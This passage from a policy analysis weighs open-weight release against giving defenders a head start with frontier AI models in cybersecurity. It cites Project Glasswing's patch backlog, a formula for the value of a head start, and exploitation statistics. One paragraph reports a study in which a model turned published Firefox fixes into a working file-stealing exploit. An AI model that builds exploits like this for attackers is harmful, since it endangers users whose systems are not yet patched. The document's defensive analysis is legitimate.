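Supporters of open-weight models reply that the developer's lack of control also has advantages. A hospital or bank can run such a model without sending confidential data to anyone. Outside researchers can inspect it directly, and some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights. The developer also can't change or discontinue a model that its users depend on.

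After commercial models refused to help in July, Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker without sending the evidence to any outside AI company.

Open weights can also reach far more defenders than a leader is likely to approve. Project Glasswing had about 200 members even after its June expansion. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. According to CBS News, more than 70 companies argued in a July letter that open-weight models "broaden defensive capability". Commey adds that volunteers who know different programs and languages can find problems that one central team would miss.

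Having more users improves protection only if they can run the model and act on what it finds. Few small organisations have the 64 chips recommended for running Kimi K3. In Commey's model, immediate release with safeguards is better than giving selected defenders a head start only if defenders start using the weights before sophisticated attackers do.

Defenders can also do much of their work with closed models that leaders have already released. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, its customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. For emergencies like Hugging Face's, Commey suggests that organisations keep a tested model, which need not be public, on their own computers, or that AI companies relax safeguards for identified responders. These measures would preserve some of the benefits of openness while a leader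 holds back its newest model.

### What a few months can buy

When a leader gives defenders a model early, they gain something only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Commey calculates the chance of this as:

chance = d ÷ (d + a) × [1 − e^(−(d + a) × length of head start)]

Here d is the yearly rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, and a is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute. The table applies the formula to his baseline and to his example of a nearly useless head start.

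| Average time defenders need | Average time attackers need | Six-month head start | One-year head start | Unlimited head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 10% | 11% | 11% |

When defenders are slow and attackers are fast, extending the head start achieves almost nothing. Even in the baseline, doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance of success within six months from 60 to 80 percent, while doubling the head start raises it only to 70 percent.

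Project Glasswing shows how hard it is to turn a head start into protection. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, fared much worse. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

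The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record on 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had been added since early September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws and rejected them.

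That record understates what the head start achieved. It covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out most of what Glasswing's members fixed in their own products, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Microsoft, a much larger supplier, issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 up to mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Much of the increase is due to AI tools, but many of those tools were on general sale, so these fixes don't measure the value of withholding Mythos Preview.

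VulnCheck also says attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders' head start had worked, because they would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. Low exploitation rates are also normal. Hackaday reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 were on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

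Lambert reasoned similarly in the autumn, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April. He pointed out that little had changed in the month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable. After a wave of serious flaws and reported attacks in October, he largely stood by this view but was less sure that "fine" was the right word. GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test because defenders had months to prepare before its weights came out.

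A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built a website that could steal Firefox users' files. The model worked out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, at a computing cost of about $1,000. Fixes published during a delay can therefore help attackers if users receive them late.

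A delay also gives the leader time to improve its safeguards. In late May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5 with a system that redirects risky requests. Those safeguards reduce misuse of Anthropic's own model but can't prevent misuse of an open-weight substitute.

Slowing research gives defenders more time to fix flaws with existing tools and safety researchers more time to work on containment and control. It doesn't give defenders advance access to the new model, because that model doesn't exist yet. The delay doesn't improve security if an attacker already has an adequate substitute, or if defenders leave the same weaknesses in place.

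Most of the defensive work will take longer than any recent delay. When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it warned that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) predicts that limits on capability will become less feasible and less effective over time, and therefore recommends preparing society for AI that others will eventually have. In cybersecurity, that means using a short delay to protect the systems whose failure would hurt the most people.
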